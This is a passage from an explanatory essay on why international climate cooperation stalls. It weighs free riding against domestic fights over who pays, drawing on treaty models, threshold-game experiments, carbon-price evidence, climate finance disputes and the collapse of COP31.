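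This condition is not demanding. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, money received in 14 years is worth about half as much as money received today, so the threat could deter cheating even if other countries took a decade to react. They also don't have to catch every cheat. In Harstad's version, if governments value each round at 80 per cent of the one before, a one in four chance of detection is enough.

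But the threat to stop cooperating for good is weak for the same reason as the threat to abandon the treaty. Once a country had cheated, all ten would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a government that expected forgiveness would have less to fear from cheating. Barrett therefore requires that a treaty rely only on threats that countries would still carry out if they could renegotiate. With three or more countries, full cooperation may then be impossible, because one country's defection does little harm to each of the others, and they would be willing to carry out only a mild punishment.

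Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the stakes rise. In one set of examples from the FAO study, a higher cost of abatement more than doubled the gains from cooperating but reduced the number of countries that could sustain full cooperation from 102 to 67. When the gains from cooperation are large, the temptation to free ride tends to be large too, and deterring it takes a harsher punishment than countries can credibly threaten.

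Requiring every threat to survive renegotiation may be too strict. Governments sometimes punish a broken promise even when doing so hurts them too, and a state that breaks one treaty may find it harder to join the next. When countries deal with each other repeatedly, the theory allows anything from no cooperation to a great deal, so it can explain gridlock in hindsight but does not show that gridlock was inevitable.

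### Costs now, benefits later

Free riding is more tempting with climate change than with many other public goods. A country that closes a coal plant pays the cost itself and pays it soon, while the benefit spreads over the whole world and takes decades to arrive. If a country expects to suffer 2 per cent of the world's climate damage, its own interest justifies spending at most $2 to prevent $100 of global harm.

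Even that $2 counts for less because the damage comes later. Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less the later they come. At a discount rate r, damage of $1,000 in n years counts today as 1,000/(1 + r)ⁿ. If the damage is 50 years away, that comes to $608 at a rate of 1 per cent and $87 at 5 per cent. If it is a century away, the figures are $370 and less than $8. Part of the case for discounting is that later generations will probably be richer. The rest is impatience, which people who aren't born yet can't vote against.

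Discounting is a different problem from free riding, however, and writers who cite the climate record often conflate the two. In the treaty model, discounting lowers b. If b halves, every country halves its abatement, inside or outside a treaty, and all the gains fall to a quarter of their previous size, but the largest stable treaty still has three members. A single world government that cared only about living voters would neglect the future in the same way. To the extent that impatience explains rising emissions, those emissions are not evidence that states cannot coordinate.

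Delay makes emissions more expensive to cut because energy equipment lasts a long time. A coal-fired power station can run for 40 years or more. Before anyone builds it, wind or solar power has to compete with the full cost of building and running it. Once it is built, the owner has already spent the construction money, so a cleaner alternative has to cost less than the station's fuel and upkeep alone. Each year without a treaty can therefore add more plants that are hard to close.

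Governments may still prefer to wait. *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* mentions several reasons: other investments pay off sooner, and a country that waits can let others develop the technology and may hope that its rivals will take on the costs first and lose their competitive edge.

Promises about distant years also suffer from what Harstad calls time inconsistency. A plan that suits today's government may not suit the one in office when the plan has to be carried out. Canada's Liberal government ratified Kyoto in 2002, and a later Conservative government withdrew from it. Harstad says a treaty can help leaders bind their successors, but Kyoto let those successors withdraw on a year's notice.

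### When cutting emissions pays for itself

People who live near a coal plant breathe cleaner air when it closes, and no foreign country can free ride on that. Suppose this local benefit makes each unit of abatement worth an extra 3 to the country that makes it. Each of the ten countries, acting alone, then abates 4 units instead of 1. The best amount for the group rises from 10 units each to 13, so countries acting alone do almost a third of what they should, up from a tenth. Local benefits also raise abatement in Harstad's model, but the largest stable treaty still has three members.

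The political scientist Thomas Hale argues in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) that cutting emissions differs from the textbook public good because it often benefits the country that does it, countries differ in how much they want it, and early action makes later action cheaper or more rewarding. On this view, the main obstacle is that too few countries have a reason to start, but those that do start can give others more reason to follow. In *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration. What happens now?* (2020), Hale gives the example of California and Germany, whose early investment in renewable energy lowered prices enough for renewables to compete with fossil fuels in many uses. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, estimated that costs fell over ten years by roughly 90 per cent for solar power and batteries and 70 per cent for wind.

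Cheaper technology can do more than the treaty of three. If the cost of abatement, c, halves, each of the ten countries doubles its abatement without any agreement, and its net benefit rises from 9.5 to 19, compared with 11.5 for members of the treaty at the original cost. Free riding still keeps countries well below the 100 each would now get from full cooperation. But once a clean technology is cheaper than the dirty one, a country gains by switching whatever the others do, so those emissions cuts don't need to be enforced.

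Somebody has to go first, though, and cheap solar panels are also partly a public good. German households paid for expensive early panels through their electricity bills, and buyers all over the world now enjoy the lower prices. A country that considered only its own costs might have waited for the Germans. Hale argues that countries have different preferences, so a few will act while most hold back. That is plausible, but differences can also do harm. In a model by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), which LSE summarises, countries with strong objections drop out as the world nears net zero emissions. This weakens the peer pressure on others, so more of them drop out.

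Countries may also follow pioneers because they learn from them. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) proposes a model in which a government that sees others adopt ambitious climate policies takes this as a sign that such policies are good for the economy. The government also sees that its own cuts now matter less, which tempts it to free ride. In the model, learning outweighs this temptation when governments are confident enough in the economic gains to accept the risk. Melnick finds that countries tend to pass more climate laws after others have done so, though that correlation alone cannot show that one law led to another.

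If cutting emissions becomes more attractive as more countries do it, there may be one equilibrium in which most countries cut emissions and another in which few do. Heal and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Tipping Climate Negotiations* that climate negotiations have this form, and that a limited group of countries could lead all the others to cut emissions by acting first.

Falling costs make this easier to believe of electricity than of steel or shipping. Hale reports that some have called for separate forms of cooperation in those industries, and concedes that the Paris Agreement cannot force laggards to act. A government that finds clean steel too expensive still has good reason to leave making it to other countries.

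## Does fear of a catastrophe make countries cooperate?

In Barrett's treaty model, damage rises smoothly, so a country that does less than its share makes the climate only slightly worse for itself. That could change with a *tipping point*, a level of warming at which part of the climate system, such as a polar ice sheet, begins a large change that people cannot stop. If governments knew exactly where that point was, and each knew that its own shortfall would push the world past it, every country would have a selfish reason to do its share, provided the others did theirs.

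In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether fear of a catastrophe makes people cooperate. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game for real money. Fear worked very well at getting the students to cooperate when they knew where the danger began, but it failed when they didn't.

### What one chip is worth

The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 and could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pot, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. The cheap chips represented ordinary emissions cuts, and the expensive ones represented something like removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each chip in the pot paid every player 5 cents, whoever had bought it. If the pot held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player lost €15. Each player also had a separate €20, so nobody could lose their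 own money.

Without the €15 loss, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs 10 cents and returns 50 cents to the group, but only 5 of those go to the buyer. An expensive chip costs more than the whole group gets back from it.

When the game includes the loss, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose all ten players give 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. Each pays €6, gets back €7.50 and ends with €12.50. A player who gives nothing while the others give 15 saves the €6, but the pot then holds only 135 chips, short of the 150 needed to avoid the €15 loss, and that player ends with €2.75. So giving 15 is best if everyone else does. If nobody else gives anything, giving nothing is best, because one player's 20 chips can't reach 150.

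Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Each player also gets the usual 5 cents, so an expensive chip costs €1 and is worth 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips and remove the danger, but each player gains by leaving the expensive chips to others. The players are therefore back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the catastrophe is as bad as before.

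### The same game with different information

The experiment had four versions, each with its own ten groups, and they differed only in what the students knew. An uncertain loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and an uncertain threshold anything from 100 to 200 chips. The instructions did not mention the climate. Before buying chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. After the students had made their choices, a computerised spinning wheel picked the unknown values.

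| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average pledges, added up | Average chips given | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, one student gave far less than pledged. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 gave too few chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four still faced a risk of at least 80 per cent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

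Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, because even the smallest possible loss was €10. A player who gave nothing instead of 15 chips saved only €5.25, after allowing for the lost returns. The result therefore applies to dangers that, even in their mildest form, would be worse than the cost of preventing them.

In theory, players who did not know the threshold should have given nothing. Only about a third did so, and slightly more gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. About four in five of the players who did not know the threshold gave less than they had pledged, and most said afterwards that they had used their pledges to get others to contribute. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged.

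These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people can't coordinate. Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned students from one university to the different versions, and the groups cooperated almost perfectly or failed completely depending on one piece of information. But the successful groups had an easy task, because each member could protect €15 by paying €6, and the target divided evenly into 15 chips each.

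### How much uncertainty is too much

Scientists will never locate a tipping point exactly, so it matters how close they need to get. If the possible thresholds cover a range of W chips, each chip lowers the risk by 1/W. Since 5 cents of the €1 comes back anyway, a player gains by buying an expensive chip if

15/W ≥ 0.95

which means that W can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line by running the game with three narrower ranges and 300 more students.

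| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Average chips given | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05, if it is the 150th | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

As better information narrowed the range, students gave more well before their chance of escaping catastrophe improved. When the range was 140 to 160, no group had any chance, although one gave 139 chips. When it was 145 to 155, even the six groups that fell short had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of escaping.

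Real warnings of a catastrophe would arrive late, after years of uncertainty. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell imitated this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 to keep or give to a shared pot over ten rounds, and a group whose pot fell short of a threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. At first the players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was within 30 per cent of $120, and others that it was within 10 per cent. The vaguer warning had no significant effect. Groups that received the more precise one gave $124 on average, compared with $101 without a warning. A pot of $124 has about a two in three chance of reaching a threshold that is within 10 per cent of $120.

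The groups that received no warning gave much more than the equilibrium of about $11 that theory predicts. They also came much closer than Barrett and Dannenberg's students to the $119 given by groups that knew the threshold. One likely reason is that every dollar improved the odds in this game, whereas the first 100 chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's game did nothing to reduce the risk. How badly uncertainty damages cooperation therefore depends on whether partial efforts help, as they usually do with emissions.

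The climate problem is also harder than these games because nobody can tell governments how likely each possible threshold is. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that uncertainty harmed cooperation most when players did not know those probabilities.

More recent experiments broadly support the earlier ones. In *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter studied 624 people and found that a threshold raises contributions and that the threat of a loss raises them further. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) found that players secured the public good 12 percentage points more often when they could buy private information about an uncertain threshold, and another 11 points more often when they could also see who had bought it.

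*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people can pay to learn the threshold and then pass it on through a network. In the model, cheap information helps groups succeed, but false information spread by well-connected people can bring cooperation close to collapse. Governments already share climate science through the IPCC, so price is probably not what keeps them from knowing the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that better science will identify the threshold in time, because warning signs may never appear, may be false alarms, or may come too late to do much except adapt.

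### A known target still leaves the bill to divide

The biologist Manfred Milinski and four colleagues had shown in 2008 that people can miss a target they know exactly. Their game was the model for Hurlstone's. Six players with €40 each could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account held less than €120 at the end, they risked losing whatever they had kept. According to *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, by Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel, half of the groups reached the target when the chance of that loss was 90 per cent, one in ten did when it was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

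A player who gave €2 in every round of a successful game kept €20. If nobody in a group gave anything, each player would keep, on average, €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Cooperation clearly left players better off only at the highest risk, and half of the groups facing that risk still failed. The players could not talk to one another, which probably explains much of the difference from Barrett and Dannenberg's groups.

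In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added pledges and unequal wealth to the game with a 50 per cent risk. To imitate a world in which some countries had grown rich by polluting, they had the computer make three players in some groups give €4 in each of the first three rounds, while the other three gave nothing. The poor players then had €28 left and the rich had €40, and all of them made their own choices for the remaining rounds. Without pledges, five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal ones did. When players could announce what they intended to give, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded.

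With ten groups in each version, the gap between five and two successes could easily be chance. Contributions within the unequal groups are more informative. In groups that succeeded, rich and poor players had each given about €20 by the end, whereas in groups that failed, the poor had given €18 on average and the rich €13. In their first free choice, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should give more in the later rounds, compared with 62 per cent of the rich.

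A threshold sets how much the group must give in total, but not how much each player must give. A player who holds out therefore has some power, because the others may prefer covering the gap to losing everything. Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, saw this happen when 540 students played the game with a 90 per cent risk in 2023. Players who gave less than their share often profited at the expense of fairer players, unless their group had too many low contributors for the rest to make up the difference.

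Some of these groups also lost money during the game whenever they fell behind schedule, as if a flood or storm had struck. Contributions rose before a loss was due and dropped afterwards, and these groups reached the final target no more often than groups without such losses. If governments behave the same way, worsening weather will not necessarily make them cooperate.

### From students to governments

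The students in these games risked pocket money and felt any loss the same day, whereas a government that cuts emissions protects people decades from now. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, a loss of €15 in 50 years counts as about €9 today, which is still more than the €5.25 a player saves by giving nothing. At 5 per cent it counts as only €1.30, and even a precisely known threshold no longer keeps the group cooperating.

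Barrett and Dannenberg's players were also equals who decided for themselves. Tavoni and colleagues urge caution about their own results because climate losses will fall unequally on countries, depending on their income and location. A minister who agrees to close coal mines also has to deal with the mine owners. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the game in which players elected others to decide for them. Voters picked representatives who contributed little and pressed other groups to make up the rest, which is a discouraging result for climate conferences.

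But governments have some advantages over the students. They meet every year, bargain face to face and can reward or penalise one another, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players exchanged two numbers and chose once. In the experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, richer communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though the committed free riders did not change their behaviour.

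For these reasons, laboratory success rates are weak evidence of how often governments would succeed. The difference in results between known and unknown thresholds is more likely to hold for governments, because it follows from the payoffs and does not depend on the players being students.

### Did 2°C and 1.5°C work as thresholds?

Governments have tried to set a threshold. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Hurlstone and colleagues object that scientists hold no such view, since they agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are. Within a year governments were discussing 1.5°C instead, and the Paris Agreement mentions both figures. The risks are substantially greater at 2°C than at 1.5°C, but that does not show that catastrophe begins at either temperature. UNEP now describes how warming could return to 1.5°C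 after exceeding it, which would make no sense if exceeding 1.5°C triggered the catastrophe.

Uncertainty this large leaves most countries with little to fear from their own failure to cut emissions. One estimate that Barrett and Dannenberg use puts the tipping point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. If every value in that range is equally likely, keeping one part per million out of the air lowers the risk by half a percentage point. Adding one part per million takes roughly 16 billion tonnes of emissions, since oceans and land absorb about half of what people emit. Canada emits a little over half a billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so it would have to emit nothing for about 30 years to lower the risk by half a point. If China emitted nothing for 30 years, the risk would fall by about 11 points, based on its 2021 emissions.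 Fear therefore gives the largest emitters a much stronger reason to act than it gives other countries.

Students who knew the threshold pledged roughly as much in total as they needed. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the pledges that followed Copenhagen virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the 2°C goal, and they see the same pattern in their groups with an unknown threshold. The resemblance is suggestive, but ordinary free riding or a dispute over who pays would also produce ambitious goals and weak pledges. The Kyoto record doesn't fit the pattern so well. Most students who did not know the threshold broke their pledges, while the countries that stayed in Kyoto kept theirs, which were small.

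The temperature goals may still have done some good. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups facing an uncertain threshold gave more than groups facing no threshold. Governments that talk about dangerous warming may cut emissions more than they would if they expected only gradual damage, but still too little to be safe.

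## Was the obstacle free riding, or a fight over who pays?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger looked for evidence that countries hold back because they want to free ride, which most writing on climate treaties assumes. They reported in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that they had found very little. They argue that climate policy depends mainly on *distributive conflict*, a struggle largely inside each country over who gains and who loses. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* contrasts their view with that of Nordhaus, who wrote in 2015 that climate treaties had largely failed because of the incentive to free ride.

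The dispute matters for the claim that humanity cannot coordinate. Free riding is a failure of coordination between countries, whereas a fight between coal miners and their opponents could block a climate law even if there were only one country in the world.

### Three predictions

Aklin and Mildenberger distinguish a strong and a weak version of the free-riding explanation and compare both with their own.

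| Explanation | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Strong free riding | Adopt no costly climate policy unless a treaty restrains free riders |
| Weak free riding | Take some steps alone, but do more when others act and less when others drop out |
| Distributive conflict | Change policy when power shifts between winners and losers at home, whatever other countries do |

The strong version of the free-riding explanation, that no country will act unless others do, is wrong. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, followed by Norway and Sweden in 1991 and Denmark in 1992, years before Kyoto. These four countries produced only about 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so they could not hope to protect their own climate by acting alone.

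The American exit from Kyoto in 2001 tests the weak version, since the world's largest emitter had just announced that it would not be bound. Governments that cared about reciprocity should then have adopted climate policies more slowly, but Aklin and Mildenberger found that the pace stayed about the same. A count of policies doesn't measure how strict they are, though. Later in 2001, the remaining members of Kyoto also made its targets easier to meet by letting Japan, Canada and Russia count more of the carbon absorbed by their forests, which helped to keep those countries in the treaty.

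Aklin and Mildenberger also point to surveys in which more than 60 per cent of Americans wanted their country to cut emissions whatever other countries did. But among 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, those who thought the major emitters were making a real effort were more likely to support climate policies at home. This link was weaker among people who wanted their own country to act unconditionally, though the pattern varied by country.

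### Byrd–Hagel and the American exit

The best-known evidence for free riding comes from the US Senate. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. They opposed any treaty that required cuts from industrialised countries without requiring new commitments from developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. On the usual reading, the Senate was refusing to let China and India free ride. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it.

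Aklin and Mildenberger read the archives differently. They argue that energy companies, manufacturers and trade unions opposed limits on carbon because of what they stood to lose, and that the exemption for developing countries gave them an argument almost any senator could accept. The vote fits this reading. Senators who wanted a strong treaty, such as John Kerry, supported the resolution alongside others who wanted no treaty, so the vote is poor evidence of what either group feared.

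George W. Bush's reversal is easier to interpret. As a candidate in 2000, he promised to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. In March 2001, less than two months after taking office, he dropped the promise in a letter to Hagel and three other senators. He also wrote that he opposed Kyoto because it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would harm the American economy. But Kyoto had exempted the same countries when he made the promise, and a limit on American power stations did not depend on Kyoto.

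Most of what had changed was domestic. California was short of electricity, energy prices had risen, and industry had been lobbying the new administration. That June, a State Department official prepared to meet the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group. According to her briefing notes, Bush had rejected Kyoto partly on the group's advice.

Foreign competition was also a real concern. American manufacturers stood to lose more business because Kyoto exempted some of their rivals. Other governments have tried to protect their industries from the same risk. Sweden cut its carbon tax for industry to a quarter of the general rate in 1993, Canada gives rebates to heavy industries that compete with foreign firms, and the European Union has given such industries free permits. In these cases, free riding and the fight over who pays overlap, because the domestic cost of a climate policy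 depends partly on what other countries do.

### What the free-riding model actually predicts

Kennard and Schnakenberg argue in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023) that these tests cannot provide evidence against free riding, because standard models of collective action do not imply that countries reciprocate each other's policies or that they do nothing without a treaty.

Barrett's treaty model supports this objection. A country acting alone in the model still makes some cuts for its own benefit, so an early carbon tax is consistent with it. The size of those cuts doesn't depend on what other countries do, because each unit of abatement is worth the same to the country either way. If each additional unit is worth less as total abatement grows, as many models assume, a country should do more when others do less. In that case, the American exit should have sped up climate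 policy elsewhere.

Melnick cites Kennard and Schnakenberg for the point that fights between domestic interest groups are compatible with free riding between countries. A government can give in to its coal industry and ignore other countries' interests at the same time.

In their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintain that the evidence for free riding is still missing. Their complaint is fair. If the free-riding explanation is compatible with both early taxes and no taxes, and with policy that either speeds up or stays level after a large emitter leaves, its supporters ought to name something it rules out.

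Even so, free riding could be important and still be hard to see, because it holds back every country at once. In the ten-country version of Barrett's model, each country acting alone abates 1 unit, while the best amount for the group is 10 units each. Suppose coal lobbies in five of the countries double the political cost of every cut, so those five abate only half a unit each. Lobbying would then explain all the differences in abatement between the countries. Yet removing the lobbies would add just 2.5 units to the total, and full cooperation would then add another 90.

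Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence therefore helps explain why some countries do more than others, but it is much weaker on why nearly all of them do too little. It still refutes the common claim that governments will not accept costly climate policies without an enforceable treaty. Their reading of the American exit also remains plausible whichever model is right, because it rests on who lobbied whom and when.

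### Do large countries do more?

Free riding should affect countries differently according to their size. A large country suffers more of the damage from its own emissions, so it has more reason to cut them. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, turned this into a test. In their model, a country of P people chooses how much each of them will abate, a, so as to maximise the welfare of its average citizen:

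b(A) − c(a)

Here A is the abatement of the whole world, b is the benefit that each person gets from it, and c is the cost per person. If every citizen abates one more unit, A rises by P. The country therefore goes on cutting until

P × b′(A) = c′(a)

where b′ and c′ are the benefit and cost of one more unit. To bring about that amount of abatement, the government has to set a carbon price equal to c′(a), and so to P × b′(A). Since b′(A) is the same everywhere, a country's carbon price should be proportional to its population.

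Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $80 of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people. A government that counted only the damage to its own citizens would charge about $14 a tonne in India, $3.40 in the United States and 10 cents in Sweden. In 2020, however, Sweden's carbon tax was over $100 a tonne, while India and the United States had no national carbon tax.

The free-riding model predicts that countries with larger populations will set higher carbon prices. Schmidt and colleagues found no sign of this in 2020 carbon prices around the world, averaged over each country's emissions, even after allowing for income and expected climate damage per person. Adding a treaty to the model makes its predictions fit the data even less well, because at most two countries would join, usually the two largest, and they would then raise their prices further above everyone else's.

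This is stronger evidence against free riding than the earlier tests, because the standard model does make this prediction. But carbon prices leave out subsidies and regulations, which make up much of climate policy in China and the United States. The missing size effect also has more than one explanation. Schmidt and colleagues show that governments would set equal prices if they cared about the whole world or if they ignored climate damage altogether. So the test makes it doubtful that governments count only the damage to their own country, but it does not show that they count the damage to everyone else.

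People who work on climate policy also tend to blame domestic opposition. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC ranked opposition from special interests, such as heavy industry, as the most important obstacle. The experts ranked free riding below most of the other obstacles.

### Countries that follow each other

Melnick found a correlation between countries' climate laws in data from 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024. When twice as many laws had been passed elsewhere, a country's chance of passing at least one law the following year was about 19 percentage points higher. Countries also tended to have stricter policies when other countries' policies were stricter.

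American presidential elections provide another test, since they suddenly change what other governments can expect from a very large emitter. If those governments saw their efforts as substitutes for American ones, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. Melnick found no significant change after Trump's victory, but after Biden's, the chance that a country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points.

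The 2020 result deserves some caution because the estimate uses about four years of data on either side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic and the new climate pledges of 2021.

Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Countries whose trading partners had set targets one percentage point stronger in 2015 went on to set their own targets about one point stronger in 2021. When a country puts a price on carbon, its neighbours become several percentage points more likely to do the same.

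These findings don't fit either explanation well. Countries that treated foreign cuts as a reason to do less would not follow each other in this way, and governments concerned only with domestic fights would not respond to other countries at all. Foreign climate policy may affect the fight at home, for example by showing that a carbon tax is affordable or by reducing the advantage of foreign competitors.

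### Concentrated losers and scattered winners

A law that closes a country's coal mines might, for example, cost 50,000 miners and mine owners an average of $40,000 each, or $2 billion in total, and save 100 million other people $30 each, or $3 billion. The country as a whole would gain, but a miner would have a strong reason to protest at parliament, and hardly anybody else would turn out to save $30.

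Olson's logic also applies here, within a single country. The winners free ride on each other's political effort, so the losers, who are fewer and have more at stake, often prevail. Distributive conflict and collective action are therefore less distinct than Aklin and Mildenberger suggest. But they are right that this kind of free riding has nothing to do with whether governments trust one another.

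The losers from climate policy are also unusually well connected. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Mildenberger calls this *double representation*. Polluting businesses such as energy companies have influence in parties of the right, and unions in the same industries have influence in parties of the left, so the industries keep their influence whichever side governs. Byrd, a Democrat, and Hagel, a Republican, illustrate this.

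Double representation can affect what a policy contains as well as whether it passes. Where employers and unions have a formal role in making policy, as in the Nordic countries, a government may be able to pass a carbon tax early by sparing the industries that would lose most. Sweden's lower rate for industry fits this pattern. The idea of double representation fits American politics in the 1990s better than today, when federal climate policy changes greatly with each president.

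*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a struggle over the value of assets, and uses this to explain why these fights become so bitter and how they might end. Cutting emissions lowers the value of *climate-forcing assets*, such as oil fields and coal plants, while failing to cut emissions lowers the value of *climate-vulnerable assets*, such as beach hotels, fisheries and farms in dry regions.

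A coal plant might make a profit of $60 million a year and emit 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A carbon price of $5 a tonne would take $25 million of that profit if the plant could not pass the cost on to customers, and a price of $12 would take all of it. The owners might bargain over the lower price, but the higher one threatens their whole business. A hotel owner whose beach is disappearing has just as much to lose if the plant stays open. The three political scientists call this kind of politics "existential".

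Changes in the value of assets also change who has power. A coal company that has lost half its value has less money for lobbying, while a growing solar industry has more. This could ease gridlock, although owners may fight hardest when they are close to losing everything. The theory is difficult to test because each side's power is hard to measure except by looking at who won. For treaties, it implies that a government that lives off oil revenue has as much at stake as an oil company and, unlike the company, takes part in the negotiations.

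### Dividing the bill between countries

Countries have fought over shares of the burden since the start of the talks. Under the 1992 convention they have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The reasoning is that rich countries caused most of the warming and can best afford to deal with it. But governments never agreed on a formula for dividing the burden. Instead, they listed the developed countries by name, so South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China still count as developing countries under the convention.

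Different measures of responsibility lead to very different answers. The figures here are rounded and cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

| | Share of world population, 2023 | Share of emissions, 2023 | Share of all emissions since 1750 | Tonnes per person, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 13% | 24% | 14 |
| European Union | 6% | 7% | 17% | 6 |
| China | 18% | 31% | 15% | 8 |
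| India | 18% | 8% | 3% | 2 |

Rich and developing countries each have a respectable principle under which they would pay less. If countries divided a $100 billion bill according to past emissions, the United States would owe $24 billion and China $15 billion, but dividing it by current emissions would change those shares to $13 billion and $31 billion. India can fairly say that the average Indian emits a seventh as much as the average American. An American senator who replied that India emits more in total than the European Union would also have a fair point.

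Countries that are especially vulnerable to warming gain most from a climate treaty, and many of them are poor. Hoogeboom (2024), in *Why Inequality, Rather than Free-Riding Concerns, is the Main Obstacle*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, recounts an argument by the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach that starts from this fact and assumes countries act purely out of self-interest. They suggested that the treaty that does most for welfare might have poor countries pay rich ones to take part. Negotiators from poor countries have instead asked rich countries to pay them.

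Hoogeboom also uses countries' pledges to argue that free riding cannot be the main obstacle. Many countries make a basic pledge and a stronger conditional one. UN figures in the thesis put warming at 2.9°C if countries meet only their basic pledges, and 2.5°C if they also meet the conditional ones. So countries promise too little even when they can make their promises depend on what others do. A country that wanted to free ride could also make a weak conditional pledge, which weakens the argument. But developing countries usually make their stronger pledges depend on outside money, which supports the view that much of the dispute is about who pays.

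Rich countries have promised such money several times. At Copenhagen in 2009, they pledged to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about $83 billion in 2020, $90 billion in 2021 and $116 billion in 2022, so rich countries met the goal two years late.

Even these totals are disputed, because loans made up most of the public money and the OECD counts them at face value. Oxfam, a charity, counted only the part of each loan that amounted to a gift and put the value of the support in 2022 at no more than $35 billion. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year before rich countries agreed, at the 2024 conference in Baku, to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035.

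The fight between rich and poor countries over climate finance is about distribution, but the shortfall in what rich countries deliver looks a lot like free riding. The $100 billion was a joint promise with no agreed share for each donor, so any one rich country could give little and leave the rest to make up the difference.

### Why a few countries can block a text

The convention's parties have never agreed on how to vote. The draft rules of procedure included an option for majority voting, which Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed. Every conference since 1995 has applied the draft rules without the voting rule, so the parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that no country objects too strongly. The chair of the 2010 conference in Cancún declared a consensus over Bolivia's protests, but a chair would find it much harder to overrule a large country or an organised group.

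Deciding by consensus favours any country that would be content with no decision, as oil exporters often are. Their behaviour is hard to explain as free riding. A country that only wanted to benefit from other countries' emissions cuts would welcome a text urging everyone else to give up oil and gas, but an oil exporter has reason to resist one because it loses income if its customers comply.

### The collapse of COP31

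The disputes over fossil fuels, money and procedure all arose at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. Turkey, the host, and Australia, which led the negotiations, proposed a main political text called the Antalya Pact. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting it. This was the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026).

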